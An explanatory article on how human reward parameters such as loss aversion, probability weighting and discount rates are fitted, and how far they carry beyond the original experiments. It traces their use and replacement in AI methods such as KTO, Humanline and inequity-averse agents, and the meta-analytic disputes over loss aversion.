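# Extrapolating human-fitted reward parameters beyond the original experiments

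## What is a human-fitted reward parameter, and what does it mean to extrapolate one?

A human-fitted reward parameter is a number that describes how people value outcomes, such as how much more weight they give a loss than an equal gain, or how quickly a reward loses value as they wait for it. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists estimate these parameters by writing a formula for human choice with one or more unknown numbers, then finding the values that best match the choices people made in an experiment. Every experiment covers a limited set of payoffs, delays, probabilities and kinds of option, which is the parameter's fitted range. Extrapolating the parameter means using it outside that range.

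Most of these numbers come from short tasks with small sums. How well they hold beyond those tasks now matters in practice, because some researchers want to build human reward functions into artificial agents. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience could help make AI systems safe, lists learning the brain's reward functions as one route. An agent with such a function could face sums, time spans and options that no participant saw.

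### From choices to a number

Suppose an experimenter offers a participant either $40 for certain or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The coin flip pays $50 on average, but many people take the $40. Economists describe such a preference with a utility function, which turns an amount of money into how much it is worth to the person. One common functional form, or shape of formula, is a power function:

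u(x) = x^α

The exponent α is unknown and has to be estimated from the participant's choices. If α is 1, every dollar adds the same utility and the participant should take the coin flip. If α is 0.5, the $40 has a utility of 6.3 and the coin flip has an average utility of 5 (half the utility of $100, which is 10), so the participant should take the $40. The two options tie when α is about 0.76. A participant who takes the $40 therefore has an α below 0.76, if the formula is right. If the same participant prefers the coin flip to a sure $30, α must also be above 0.58, and further choices narrow the range.

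This person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is worth exactly as much to them as the gamble, is somewhere between $30 and $40. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured certainty equivalents by having participants choose on a computer between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts. Each participant then chose between the gamble and each of seven new amounts, spaced more closely around the point where they had switched. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected as the certainty equivalent. For a 50% chance of $100, the median was $36. A power function with α = 0.68 reproduces that answer.

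People are not perfectly consistent, however. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in different sessions, and the correlation between the first and second answers, across participants, averaged only 0.55. A formula that allowed no mistakes would fail at the first inconsistent choice. Researchers therefore add a noise term, which turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(gamble) − U(sure amount)]))

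Here U is the average utility of each option, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow U. With α at 0.68, the coin flip's average utility is 1.35 higher than that of a sure $30. If β is 0, the participant picks at random, so the probability of taking the coin flip is 50%. The probability is 79% if β is 1 and 98% if β is 3.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the usual way to find both numbers, called maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair of α and β, the formula gives a probability for each choice the participant made. A computer adds up the logarithms of those probabilities and searches for the pair that makes the sum largest. Since the sum can have several local peaks, Wilson and Collins advise running the search from many starting points. The result is one pair of numbers for the whole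 session.

Wilson and Collins also recommend testing parameter recovery by simulating the choices of an artificial participant whose parameters are known, fitting the formula to those choices, and checking whether the fitted parameters match the known ones. They point out that this test shows how well fitting works in the best case, because the process behind real choices is probably more complicated than any formula. Fitting also cannot supply information that the experiment left out, such as how people treat losses when a gambling task contains only gains.

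Even with a well-designed task, researchers must choose which formula to fit. A person can refuse a gamble that mixes a gain with a loss because they dislike losses or because they dislike risk in general. *Dual-task effects of walking-speed on inhibitory control and decision-making under risk* separated these two causes by including gambles with gains only, and fitted a curvature parameter, a loss parameter and a noise term together. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives* instead assumed that value rises linearly with money, and fitted only loss aversion and noise to each person's 512 gambles. Both papers report a number called loss aversion, but the two numbers do not mean quite the same thing, because each depends on the rest of its formula.

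### The main formulas

The best-known set of human-fitted parameters belongs to cumulative prospect theory, the model in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. In this model people do not value their total wealth. They value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. The value function has two parts:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses

The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, so each extra dollar gained or lost counts slightly less than the one before. The median λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, was 2.25, which means a loss of $100 weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of $100. Loss aversion also appears in the raw answers, where the median participant required a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

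People in this model also treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and a slightly higher value, 0.69, for losses. With γ at 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 95% chance gets 0.79. Where a gamble has many outcomes, the theory applies w to the chance of getting at least a given amount, which prevents it from ranking a plainly worse gamble above a better one.

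These values give the coin flip for $100 a certainty equivalent of about $37, close to the $36 that participants gave. The simple power function matches that answer with an exponent of 0.68. The exponent here is 0.88 because the weighting function accounts for part of the caution. An exponent fitted with one formula will give wrong answers in another, even for the gamble it was fitted to.

For rewards that arrive later, the central parameter is the discount rate, k, the rate at which a reward loses value per unit of delay. The standard experiment offers a small reward soon or a larger one later. Two functional forms compete to describe the choices. If A is the amount and D the delay, then

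exponential: V = A × exp(−kD)

hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kD)

Under the exponential form, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of waiting, while under the hyperbolic form that fraction shrinks as the wait gets longer. The hyperbola usually fits better, but not always. In *Prefrontal and Striatal Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations*, it fit better in 64%, 72% and 94% of sessions for three monkeys.

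Some parameters concern other people's payoffs. Inequity aversion, for example, is how much a person dislikes having less or more than someone else. The usual formula subtracts a share of the gap from the person's own payoff, with one fitted number for having less and another for having more.

### Similar numbers from the brain

Neuroscientists can fit the same kinds of formula to brain recordings instead of choices. In *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, Tom and colleagues (2007) scanned 16 people while they accepted or rejected coin flips with gains of $10 to $40 and losses of $5 to $20. The median loss aversion estimated from their choices was 1.93, with individuals ranging from 0.99 (no loss aversion) to 6.75. The researchers also measured how steeply brain activity rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. In the striatum, a region deep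 in the brain that responds to rewards, the fall was steeper than the rise in 14 of the 16 people. The difference between the two slopes tended to be larger in people whose choices were more loss-averse.

That is good evidence that the behavioural number corresponds to something in the brain, at least for these gambles. Discount rates, however, can differ between regions of the same brain. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, researchers played rats a tone that signalled a possible reward after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds, and recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in several parts of the striatum. They fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to the responses, and with both, the discount rate was highest in the dorsolateral striatum and lowest in the ventral striatum. A designer who wanted a single discount rate from such recordings would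 have to choose a region.

Differences between people's brain signals also don't always match differences in their choices. *Mesolimbic dopamine D2 receptors and neural representations of subjective value* reports no significant correlation between people's discount rates and the strength of value signals in any of four brain regions. These correlations are uncertain enough that a moderate link could still exist, but a neural estimate is not necessarily a more accurate version of the behavioural one.

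### What a typical experiment contains

Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates, which many later researchers have borrowed, come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student attended three one-hour sessions and received a flat $25, so their choices did not affect their pay. In the researchers' experience, paying people for their choices made little difference in simple gambles like these. The main set had 56 gambles, half with gains and half with losses, with amounts up to $400 and probabilities from 1% to 99%. Only six other problems mixed gains with losses. The researchers described the weighting function as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

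Experiments in a brain scanner tend to involve more choices and less money. Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues (2019), in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, offered 108 people in Tel Aviv 256 coin-flip gambles each. The largest possible gain was 40 shekels (about $11) and the largest loss was 20 shekels (about $5). Participants had four seconds to accept or reject each gamble. They earned about $32 for two hours. The experimenters also drew one gamble at random and played it for real if the participant had accepted it. Before the task, each participant received 20 shekels in cash, enough to cover the largest loss.

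On each trial in these studies, a participant compares two options written by the experimenter. The delays are short, lasting seconds for animals and usually days to months for people. A few experiments have used larger sums of money. Tversky and Kahneman describe one by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. That is a large amount for a laboratory experiment but small compared with the value of a house or a pension.

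### Predicting choices and setting an objective

A forecaster can use a fitted parameter to predict what people will choose, whereas a designer can put it into the objective of an agent, which then looks for the option that scores highest.

Consider a choice between a sure $9 and a 5% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $5 on average, but Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with their median parameters, gives it a certainty equivalent of about $10. Their median participant valued it even higher, at $14. A forecaster using the formula would predict, correctly, that a typical person will take the gamble. An agent that has the formula as its objective also takes the gamble, and on average ends up with $4 less than the sure $9. If it faces a thousand such choices and considers them one at a time, it gives up about $4,000 on average.

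Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on what its users want. Tversky and Kahneman meant their theory to describe how people choose, not how they should. Some people might want an agent to respect their loss aversion, since losses may hurt them more than gains please them. It is harder to see why they would want it to treat a 5% chance as a 13% chance. Mineault and colleagues argue that a naive copy of the whole brain would reproduce human weaknesses along with the strengths, so they favour copying only selected properties.

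Errors also have different effects in the two uses. A forecaster's errors average out over the situations people actually meet, and the noise term absorbs some of the misfit. If a formula badly overvalues one option in a thousand, the forecaster will seldom notice. But an agent that scores all thousand options and takes the best may well pick the overvalued one, because its score is too high.

Developers of language models have met this problem because they often fit a reward model, a program that predicts which of two texts people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that maximizing this score alone can worsen other qualities of the text, such as its grammar. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

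### Four ways to leave the fitted range

The most obvious way to extrapolate a reward parameter is to apply it to larger stakes. A pension fund may deal in sums a million times larger than Tversky and Kahneman's $400. Under a power function, multiplying every payoff in a gamble by a million also multiplies its certainty equivalent by exactly a million. Tversky and Kahneman found that certainty equivalents were roughly proportional to stakes up to $400, although for gains they rose slightly more slowly. The departure was small enough for them to keep the power function. Their data don't show how large it becomes at higher sums, or whether another family of utility functions, such as one with an upper limit, would fit better there.

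An agent can also plan over longer horizons. Suppose a person values $100 in 30 days at $80 today. The exponential discount function matches that answer with a k of about 0.0074 per day, and the hyperbolic function matches it with a k of about 0.0083 per day. But for $100 in a year, the exponential function gives a present value of about $7, while the hyperbolic function gives about $25.

New kinds of option are harder to measure on a scale. Laboratory options consist of an amount, a stated probability and perhaps a delay. When an agent chooses between medical treatments or building projects, the outcomes are not sums of money and nobody has stated the probabilities. Evidence suggests that the parameters would differ in such cases. People would rather bet on uncertain events in fields they know well than on chance devices with matched odds, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded from this that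 different domains call for different weighting functions. They also suspected that the weights change with the number of outcomes and the spacing between them, even when all the outcomes are in dollars.

Stronger search, usually called greater optimization pressure, means that the agent compares far more options than any participant did, or builds new ones. Participants in the studies above never had to look for a good gamble, so their choices provide no evidence about what the formula would rank first among a million candidates. Search can also take an agent outside the fitted range while every payoff stays below $400. For example, an agent could combine three independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of winning, into one that pays only if all three succeed. The combined gamble would have a one-in-a-million chance of winning, whereas the smallest probability that Tversky and Kahneman's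 participants saw was 1%, which is ten thousand times larger.

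## Where have such parameters entered AI systems, and what became of the fitted values?

Developers have built several AI systems on formulas from research on human choice. Most developers kept the shape of the formula but replaced the fitted values. The best-documented case is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for training language models that starts from the value function in cumulative prospect theory.

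### Loss aversion in language-model training

Language models learn to give good answers partly from human feedback. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, each training example is a pair of texts, one of which somebody preferred. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to work with simpler feedback, a label of good or bad on a single text.

Tversky and Kahneman's value function takes an amount of money as its input. Texts have no price, so KTO uses this quantity instead:

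r = log(P_new / P_start)

P_new is the probability the model in training gives the text, and P_start is the probability a frozen copy from before training gives it. If training doubles the text's probability, r is 0.69. The reference point, z, is an estimate of the average r over the model's own texts, which measures how much the model has changed overall. A text counts as a gain if its r is above z.

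Ethayarajh and colleagues began with the published exponent of 0.88 and the published loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. Neither number is in the finished method. They dropped the exponent because it made the optimization numerically unstable. A likely reason is that a power curve with an exponent below 1 is infinitely steep at the reference point, and every text sits at that point when training begins, because the model and its frozen copy are still identical. They replaced the power curve with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)):

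value of a good text = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z))

value of a bad text = λ_U × σ(β × (z − r))

D and U stand for desirable and undesirable. The steepness β is a multiplier inside a logistic function, as it was in the noise term for human choices, but here developers set it by hand. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values from 0.01 to 1, depending on the model's size and earlier training.

Both curves flatten as gains grow, but only the logistic curve has a ceiling. Under the power curve with an exponent of 0.88, a gain ten times larger is always worth 7.6 times as much. Under the logistic curve with β at 0.1, a gain of 10 lifts the value 0.23 above its midpoint, a gain of 100 lifts it 0.50, and a gain of 1,000 adds almost nothing more. The curves therefore differ most for extreme gains, which are the cases that matter in extrapolation.

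The ceiling also seems to be part of why KTO works. Where the curve is nearly flat, a text has almost no influence on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that if a text is labelled good but the model assigns it a very low probability, the label may be wrong, so ignoring the text can help. The original power curve would be much less effective at this, because its slope at a gain of 100 is still 58% of its slope at a gain of 1.

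Loss aversion changed even more than the curvature. The single coefficient λ became two weights, λ_D for good texts and λ_U for bad ones, and both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion at all. Where the numbers of good and bad examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × number of good examples) / (λ_U × number of bad examples)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Good examples as a group then count at least as much as bad ones, whereas a human coefficient of 2.25 would make the bad ones count more than twice as much.

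Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this range based on benchmark scores. They suggest that good answers raise most benchmark scores more than bad answers lower them. The best ratio also varied with the data: 4 to 3 for a mixture of three feedback datasets and 1 to 1 for the UltraFeedback dataset. They also suggest that a heavier weight on bad examples may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding the worst outputs matters most.

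One experiment comes close to testing the human value. It used a balanced dataset and halved the weight on good texts, so that bad texts counted twice as much. The model's score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, and from 53.5 to 47.0 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Its score on a programming benchmark rose slightly, from 30.9 to 32.2. Doubling the weight on good texts also lowered the reasoning and mathematics scores, to 45.3 and 43.0. A coefficient that describes how people feel about losing money was evidently a poor setting for this model on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't test whether the coefficient describes people correctly.

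KTO's two weights differ slightly in meaning from λ. In prospect theory, λ applies whenever an outcome falls below the reference point, whereas KTO assigns weights by label, so a text labelled good keeps the weight λ_D even while its r is below the reference point z. The two definitions agree only once training has moved every good text above the reference point and every bad text below it.

KTO still learns which texts are good from the labels, and prospect theory supplies only the shape of the objective, a prior assumption about how value changes around a reference point. That shape seems to help. The score on BIG-Bench Hard dropped from 52.6 to 6.1 when a straight line replaced the logistic curve, and to 43.2 with a curve that bends the same way for gains and losses. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answer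 to a reference answer 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the DPO model.

These comparisons do not include the original power curve, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from resembling human valuation. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a value function for monetary gambles, which they acknowledge is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

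*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) has since taken the same curve further from its origin, using it to train agents for continuous control tasks, in which a robot, for example, makes a long series of movements. Its method, PRESA, learns from stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. Loss aversion again becomes two weights, and a tunable number, η, sets how much the safe examples count relative to the unsafe ones. Designers might want human caution about losses when training for safety, but here too the developer chooses η.

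### Probability weighting in Humanline

KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, the distortion of probabilities. The reasoning is that people never see the full range of texts a model might produce. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores it to try to explain why language models usually improve more when they write new texts during training (online training) than when they learn from a fixed collection (offline training), even though online training is slower and less stable.

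Liu and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness depends on what people perceive it as likely to produce. If people overweight extreme outcomes, the training texts should come from a distribution with the same distortion. Nobody has measured how people perceive probabilities over so many possible texts, and Liu and colleagues consider such a measurement intractable. They assume that the weighting function has the same shape for text as for money.

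The derivation applies that function far outside its fitted range, since the 1992 experiment contained no probability below 1%. For a very small probability p, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function is close to p^γ. Liu and colleagues use this approximation because any particular text is extremely improbable. A text of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With γ at 0.61, the formula gives it a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is over 500 billion times its probability.

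The final algorithm avoids this problem because it contains no γ. The derivation first yields a rule that rejects tokens at random, with γ setting the distribution of a random threshold. Liu and colleagues then replace the random threshold with fixed limits, which are faster and more stable. For each token, they clip the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a reference copy. Clipping to a range of 0.22 to 4.48 worked best for following instructions, and moderate changes to the range made little difference.

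They prove that the clipping already common in language-model training is a special case of a broader version of the random rule. In that case, the quantity derived from γ grows without limit, while the human γ lies between 0 and 1, so the proof connects two families of formulas but doesn't make the algorithm use a value measured in humans. Another of their results requires a value function with a maximum, which KTO's logistic curve has but the power function they print lacks.

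Humanline combines clipping with frequent updates to the reference copy. In tests on following instructions, it let models trained on fixed data match models trained online. With one common training method, it reached that level more than six times faster. The updates brought most of the improvement, but clipping was also needed to match online training. The same clipping range worked for mathematics, where the model could collect new answers 64 times less often and still reach the same accuracy.

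The mathematics result makes the psychological explanation harder to assess, because an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong however people perceive probabilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in human language. But developers originally introduced clipping to keep training stable, and that could explain the benefit without psychology. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to generated text.

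### Inequity-averse agents

The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999:

U = own payoff − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which others are behind)

Each average is taken over all the other players, counting as zero anyone who is not ahead (for a) or not behind (for b). The coefficient a measures something like envy and b something like guilt. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles and finds averages of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b. The estimates vary widely, and about 40% of the estimates for a are zero or negative.

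Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built the formula into artificial agents that learn by trial and error. After trying a range of coefficients, they got their strongest results with an envy coefficient (a) of 5 and a guilt coefficient (b) of 0.05. That value of a is more than ten times the human average and exceeds 4, the largest value Fehr and Schmidt assigned to anyone when they calibrated their model. The value of b is less than a sixth of the human average.

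The comparison is not exact, because the same coefficient has a different effect in the agents' version of the formula. Fehr and Schmidt's version applies to a game with one set of payoffs, whereas the agents collect rewards at different times over 1,000 steps. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total in which old rewards gradually fade, and applied the penalties to the gaps between these totals at every step. A single reward can thus cause a penalty many times. If totals kept 90% of their value from one step to the next, a one-apple lead would reduce an agent's reward by 0.05 at first and by about 0.5 altogether, which is close to the human figure for guilt. Falling one apple behind would reduce it by about 50 altogether, which is even further from the human figure for envy.

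Five agents played each of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too fast. Agents could also fine one another, which took 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the reward of the agent receiving it. Guilt helped most in Cleanup, where envy brought no improvement. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining the others, though the fines caused large losses of reward. Hughes and colleagues also found that agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so cooperation lasted only if most of the group had it.

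Hughes and colleagues checked whether the agents behaved like people in a simpler setting, the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%. In small two-player versions with apples, purely selfish agents never gave any away, while guilty agents gave some away even when doing so could only reduce their own reward. This agrees with the direction of human behaviour in a task very like the original experiments, but it does not show that people would act as these agents did in Cleanup or Harvest.

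### Agents that keep the original numbers

Researchers are more likely to keep the fitted values when an agent stands in for a person. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates games between "human" agents, which use Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters unchanged, and "AI" agents, which maximize their average reward with no human distortion.

The games are small, with two actions per player and payoffs from −10 to 4 points. Replacing the original experiment's dollars with points doesn't change the ranking of options, provided that value follows a power curve with the same exponent for gains and losses. A less obvious change is that some of the human agents learn as they play and apply the formula to their own estimates of long-run reward, relative to a reference point that shifts with experience, whereas participants in 1992 saw stated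 amounts and probabilities.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, most pairs of agents ended up betraying each other, as standard theory predicts. In one pairing, a simulated human agent that learned during play cooperated about 10% of the time, and Waldner and colleagues could not explain why. They describe their work as an early framework for analysis, not a predictive model. Since the games had no human participants, this cooperation could reflect human psychology or just how the learning algorithm handles the formula.

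Others use the human estimates as a benchmark. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) estimated loss aversion (λ) in four language models and compared the results with the human figure of 2.25. They note that human estimates range from 1.8 to 2.7. The models scored between 1.12 and 1.90 by default, and up to 3.00 when a prompt told them to behave like a loss-averse investor. A language model can therefore have a measurable λ that no developer set, and changing the prompt can shift it by more than the width of the human range.

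### Inferring reward functions from the brain

In their survey of neuroscience and AI safety, Mineault and colleagues propose a more direct route. Researchers would use brain and behavioural data to infer the reward functions that guide human learning, then use the results to design objectives for AI systems. The approach is appealing because people pursue many goals at once without anyone writing them down, while engineers struggle to specify even simple objectives correctly.

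According to the survey, developers should not copy human loss functions exactly. A loss function is the quantity that a learning system tries to minimize, and is unrelated to loss aversion. This advice fits the survey's wider argument for copying only selected properties of the brain, but designers cannot tell from the data alone which properties to select.

The proposal would also depend more on its parameter values than KTO does. KTO's labels mark which texts are good, so its developers could change λ freely and keep whatever worked. An agent that took its whole objective from an inferred reward function might have no separate information to correct a wrong parameter. The proposal is still a research programme, so nobody yet knows which fitted values developers would keep in a working agent.

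### What the cases share

| System | Value fitted to people | Value in the system | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, curvature | 0.88 | None; logistic curve with β from 0.01 to 1 | Numerical stability, then benchmark scores |
| KTO, loss aversion | Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains | Good examples count 1 to 1.5 times as much as bad ones | Benchmark scores |
| Humanline | γ = 0.61 | None; probability ratios clipped to 0.22–4.48 | Benchmark scores |
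| Inequity-averse agents | a = 0.47, b = 0.33 | a = 5, b = 0.05 | Results in the games |
| Simulated humans in Waldner and colleagues' games | 0.88, 2.25, 0.61, 0.69 | Unchanged | Tversky and Kahneman's estimates |

When developers wanted a system to perform well, they kept the general shape of the human formula and chose new numbers or functions by trial and error. They kept the original values only in agents meant to represent people. This is reasonable engineering, since there is no particular reason to expect a number that predicts choices between small gambles to be the best setting for training a language model.

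It also means the success of these systems is weak evidence for extrapolating fitted parameters. The tests of KTO and Humanline measured the quality of a model's answers, and the tests of the inequity-averse agents measured how well a group of agents did in a game. None of these tests compared the fitted value with people's choices at larger stakes or over longer delays. The systems also don't show that the fitted values fail there, because the developers discarded those values for other reasons.

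## Does the number describe people or the experiment?

A fitted parameter is worth extrapolating only if it measures something that people carry from one situation to the next. Loss aversion is a good test case because researchers have estimated it hundreds of times. Their estimates depend heavily on which gambles they offered, and researchers still disagree about how much loss aversion remains after accounting for the choice of gambles.

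### Three averages for one coefficient

In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. They estimated the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That interval excludes Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 2.25.

Two other meta-analyses found much lower averages. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, in *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts*, found 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Loss aversion is not robust*, reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and found 1.07 for unordered lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses. According to Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, that result does not differ significantly from 1, the value that means no loss aversion. If value rises in a straight line with money, a person with a λ of 1.96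 needs a possible gain of $196 to accept an even chance of losing $100, while a person with a λ of 1.07 needs $107.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of studies. Brown and colleagues included stock prices, television game shows and transport surveys as well as laboratory gambles, and they mostly used each article's reported estimates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart accepted only published experiments that mixed gains with losses and had raw data available. They refitted all the data with one version of cumulative prospect theory, which gave 19 estimates from 17 articles. Only six of the estimates showed significant loss aversion.

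Averages of λ also tend to come out too high. Zeif and Yechiam explain why in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (2022). A person who gives losses twice the weight of gains has a λ of 2, and a person who does the reverse has a λ of 0.5. The two are equally far from neutral (λ = 1), but their average is 1.25. In the 2021 working paper that preceded their article, Brown and colleagues found 85 cases where both the mean and the median λ of the participants were reported. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Their statistical model gives less weight to imprecise estimates, which are often the largest ones, so this skew affects the final figure of 1.955 less than it affects the raw data.

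Brown and colleagues also checked whether features of the studies, such as the type of participant, the reward and the functional form, could explain why the estimates differed. Together these features explained only 14.4% of the variance. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than those from published ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

A developer who looks up λ in the literature could therefore reasonably conclude that it is anywhere from 1.07 to 1.96. The same disagreement can affect language models' choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the abstract of one meta-analysis at a time and then offered it a series of gambles. Its λ was 1.79 with Brown and colleagues' abstract, 1.04 with Yechiam and Zeif's, and 1.09 with no abstract. The prompt told the model to answer using only the text provided, so it may have been following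 instructions.

### How a list of gambles can produce loss aversion

Many researchers measure λ with a list of gambles in which the possible gain stays fixed and the possible loss rises from one gamble to the next. They divide the gain by the smallest loss that the participant refuses. Suppose every gamble offers an even chance of winning $100, and the losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100. A participant who accepts the first two and refuses the others gets a λ of 2. But somebody who ignored the amounts and accepted the first half of the list would get the same score. If participants picked their stopping points at random, their average λ would be above 3.

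Zeif and Yechiam tested how much the order and range of losses affect measured loss aversion. They started with a study by Mrkva and colleagues (2020), which presented losses in increasing order and found loss aversion even for losses of 2 to 7 euros. With the original list, Zeif and Yechiam's online participants had an average loss-aversion parameter (λ) of 1.59. Showing the same gambles in random order reduced it to 1.32. They then centred the losses on the gain, so that participants could win $6 or lose $4, $5, $6, $7 or $8. The average fell to 0.92, and about half the participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6.

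The wording had a smaller effect. λ averaged 1.00 when participants chose between "accept" and "reject", and 0.84 when they chose between the gamble and getting zero, which is the same decision. Rejecting the gamble keeps things as they are, so some of what looks like dislike of losses may be a preference for doing nothing.

Even with balanced lists, people became more cautious as the amounts grew. In one study, 64% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $10, 50% accepted it at $20 and 35% at $40. The average λ was 1.16 for gambles around $40, and 1.54 across the studies that used $100. These gambles were hypothetical, but participants showed no loss aversion for small amounts of real money either. When Zeif and Yechiam used real money, 69% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. But those participants had just received $8 to cover their losses,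 which may have made them more willing to gamble.

This pattern conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's value function as well as with the fitted value of λ. The function uses the same λ for losses of every size, so a person who accepts an even gamble at $10 should also accept it at $100. If λ depends on the amount, an agent needs to know how it changes, and a single coefficient fitted at one size doesn't provide that information.

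There is also plenty of evidence that loss aversion is common. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), in *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion*, call loss-averse behaviour "nearly ubiquitous" and list examples among professional traders, taxi drivers and capuchin monkeys. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, offer a way to reconcile the findings by identifying six conditions that make loss-averse choices more likely. These include high stakes, large nominal amounts, a safe option framed as the status quo, and very attractive gambles elsewhere in the experiment. Loss aversion can be common under such conditions and still vary in strength from one to another.

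### Changing the range of gains and losses

Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, suggested that λ varies because people judge a gain against other gains they have recently seen, and a loss against other losses. This is a form of range adaptation, in which people scale value to the rewards currently on offer.

In a simple version of the idea, a participant judges each gain as a fraction of the largest gain they see, and each loss as a fraction of the largest loss. Suppose those are $40 and $20, and a gamble offers an even chance of winning $20 or losing $12. The gain has a value of 0.5 and the loss 0.6, so the participant refuses, even though the gamble is worth $4 on average.

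This participant is indifferent whenever the gain is twice the loss. A researcher who fits the standard formula will therefore report a λ of 2, although the participant doesn't give losses extra weight. The 2 is the largest gain divided by the largest loss. It would be 1 if both ranges ended at $40, and 0.5 if the gains ended at $20 and the losses at $40.

Tom and colleagues' brain-imaging study found a median λ of 1.93, and its largest gain was also twice its largest loss. Walasek and Stewart repeated that arrangement and varied it. In their first experiment, 358 people recruited online each accepted or rejected 64 hypothetical coin flips. Gains and losses each ran up to either $20 or $40, which made four groups. A second experiment repeated the design with new participants, a third used wider ranges, and a fourth took place in a laboratory and paid out a tenth of the amount on one randomly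 chosen gamble.

| Largest gain | Largest loss | λ if people adapted fully | Median λ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 2 | 1.79, 1.59, 1.81 |
| $20 | $20 | 1 | 1.00, 1.01 |
| $40 | $40 | 1 | 1.02, 1.02, 1.23 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.5 | 0.88, 0.81, 0.93 |
| $60 | $20 | 3 | 2.28 |
| $20 | $60 | 0.33 | 1.01 |

Loss aversion appeared when gains covered the wider range, disappeared or weakened when the ranges were equal, and usually reversed when losses covered the wider range. The exception was the group with losses of up to $60, whose λ stayed at 1. Walasek and Stewart suggest that these participants may have changed their strategy because so many of the gambles were bad.

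The finding also offers another explanation for the steeper response to losses that Tom and colleagues saw in the striatum. If neurons adapt to the range of amounts offered, their activity should change about twice as much per dollar over a $20 range of losses as over a $40 range of gains. Walasek and Stewart point out that these brain regions may represent relative value.

### A dispute about what had changed

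Walasek and Stewart showed each group a different set of gambles, so they fitted λ to different questions for each group. André and de Langhe objected to this in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*. When they fitted λ only to the gambles every group had seen, the differences between the groups disappeared.

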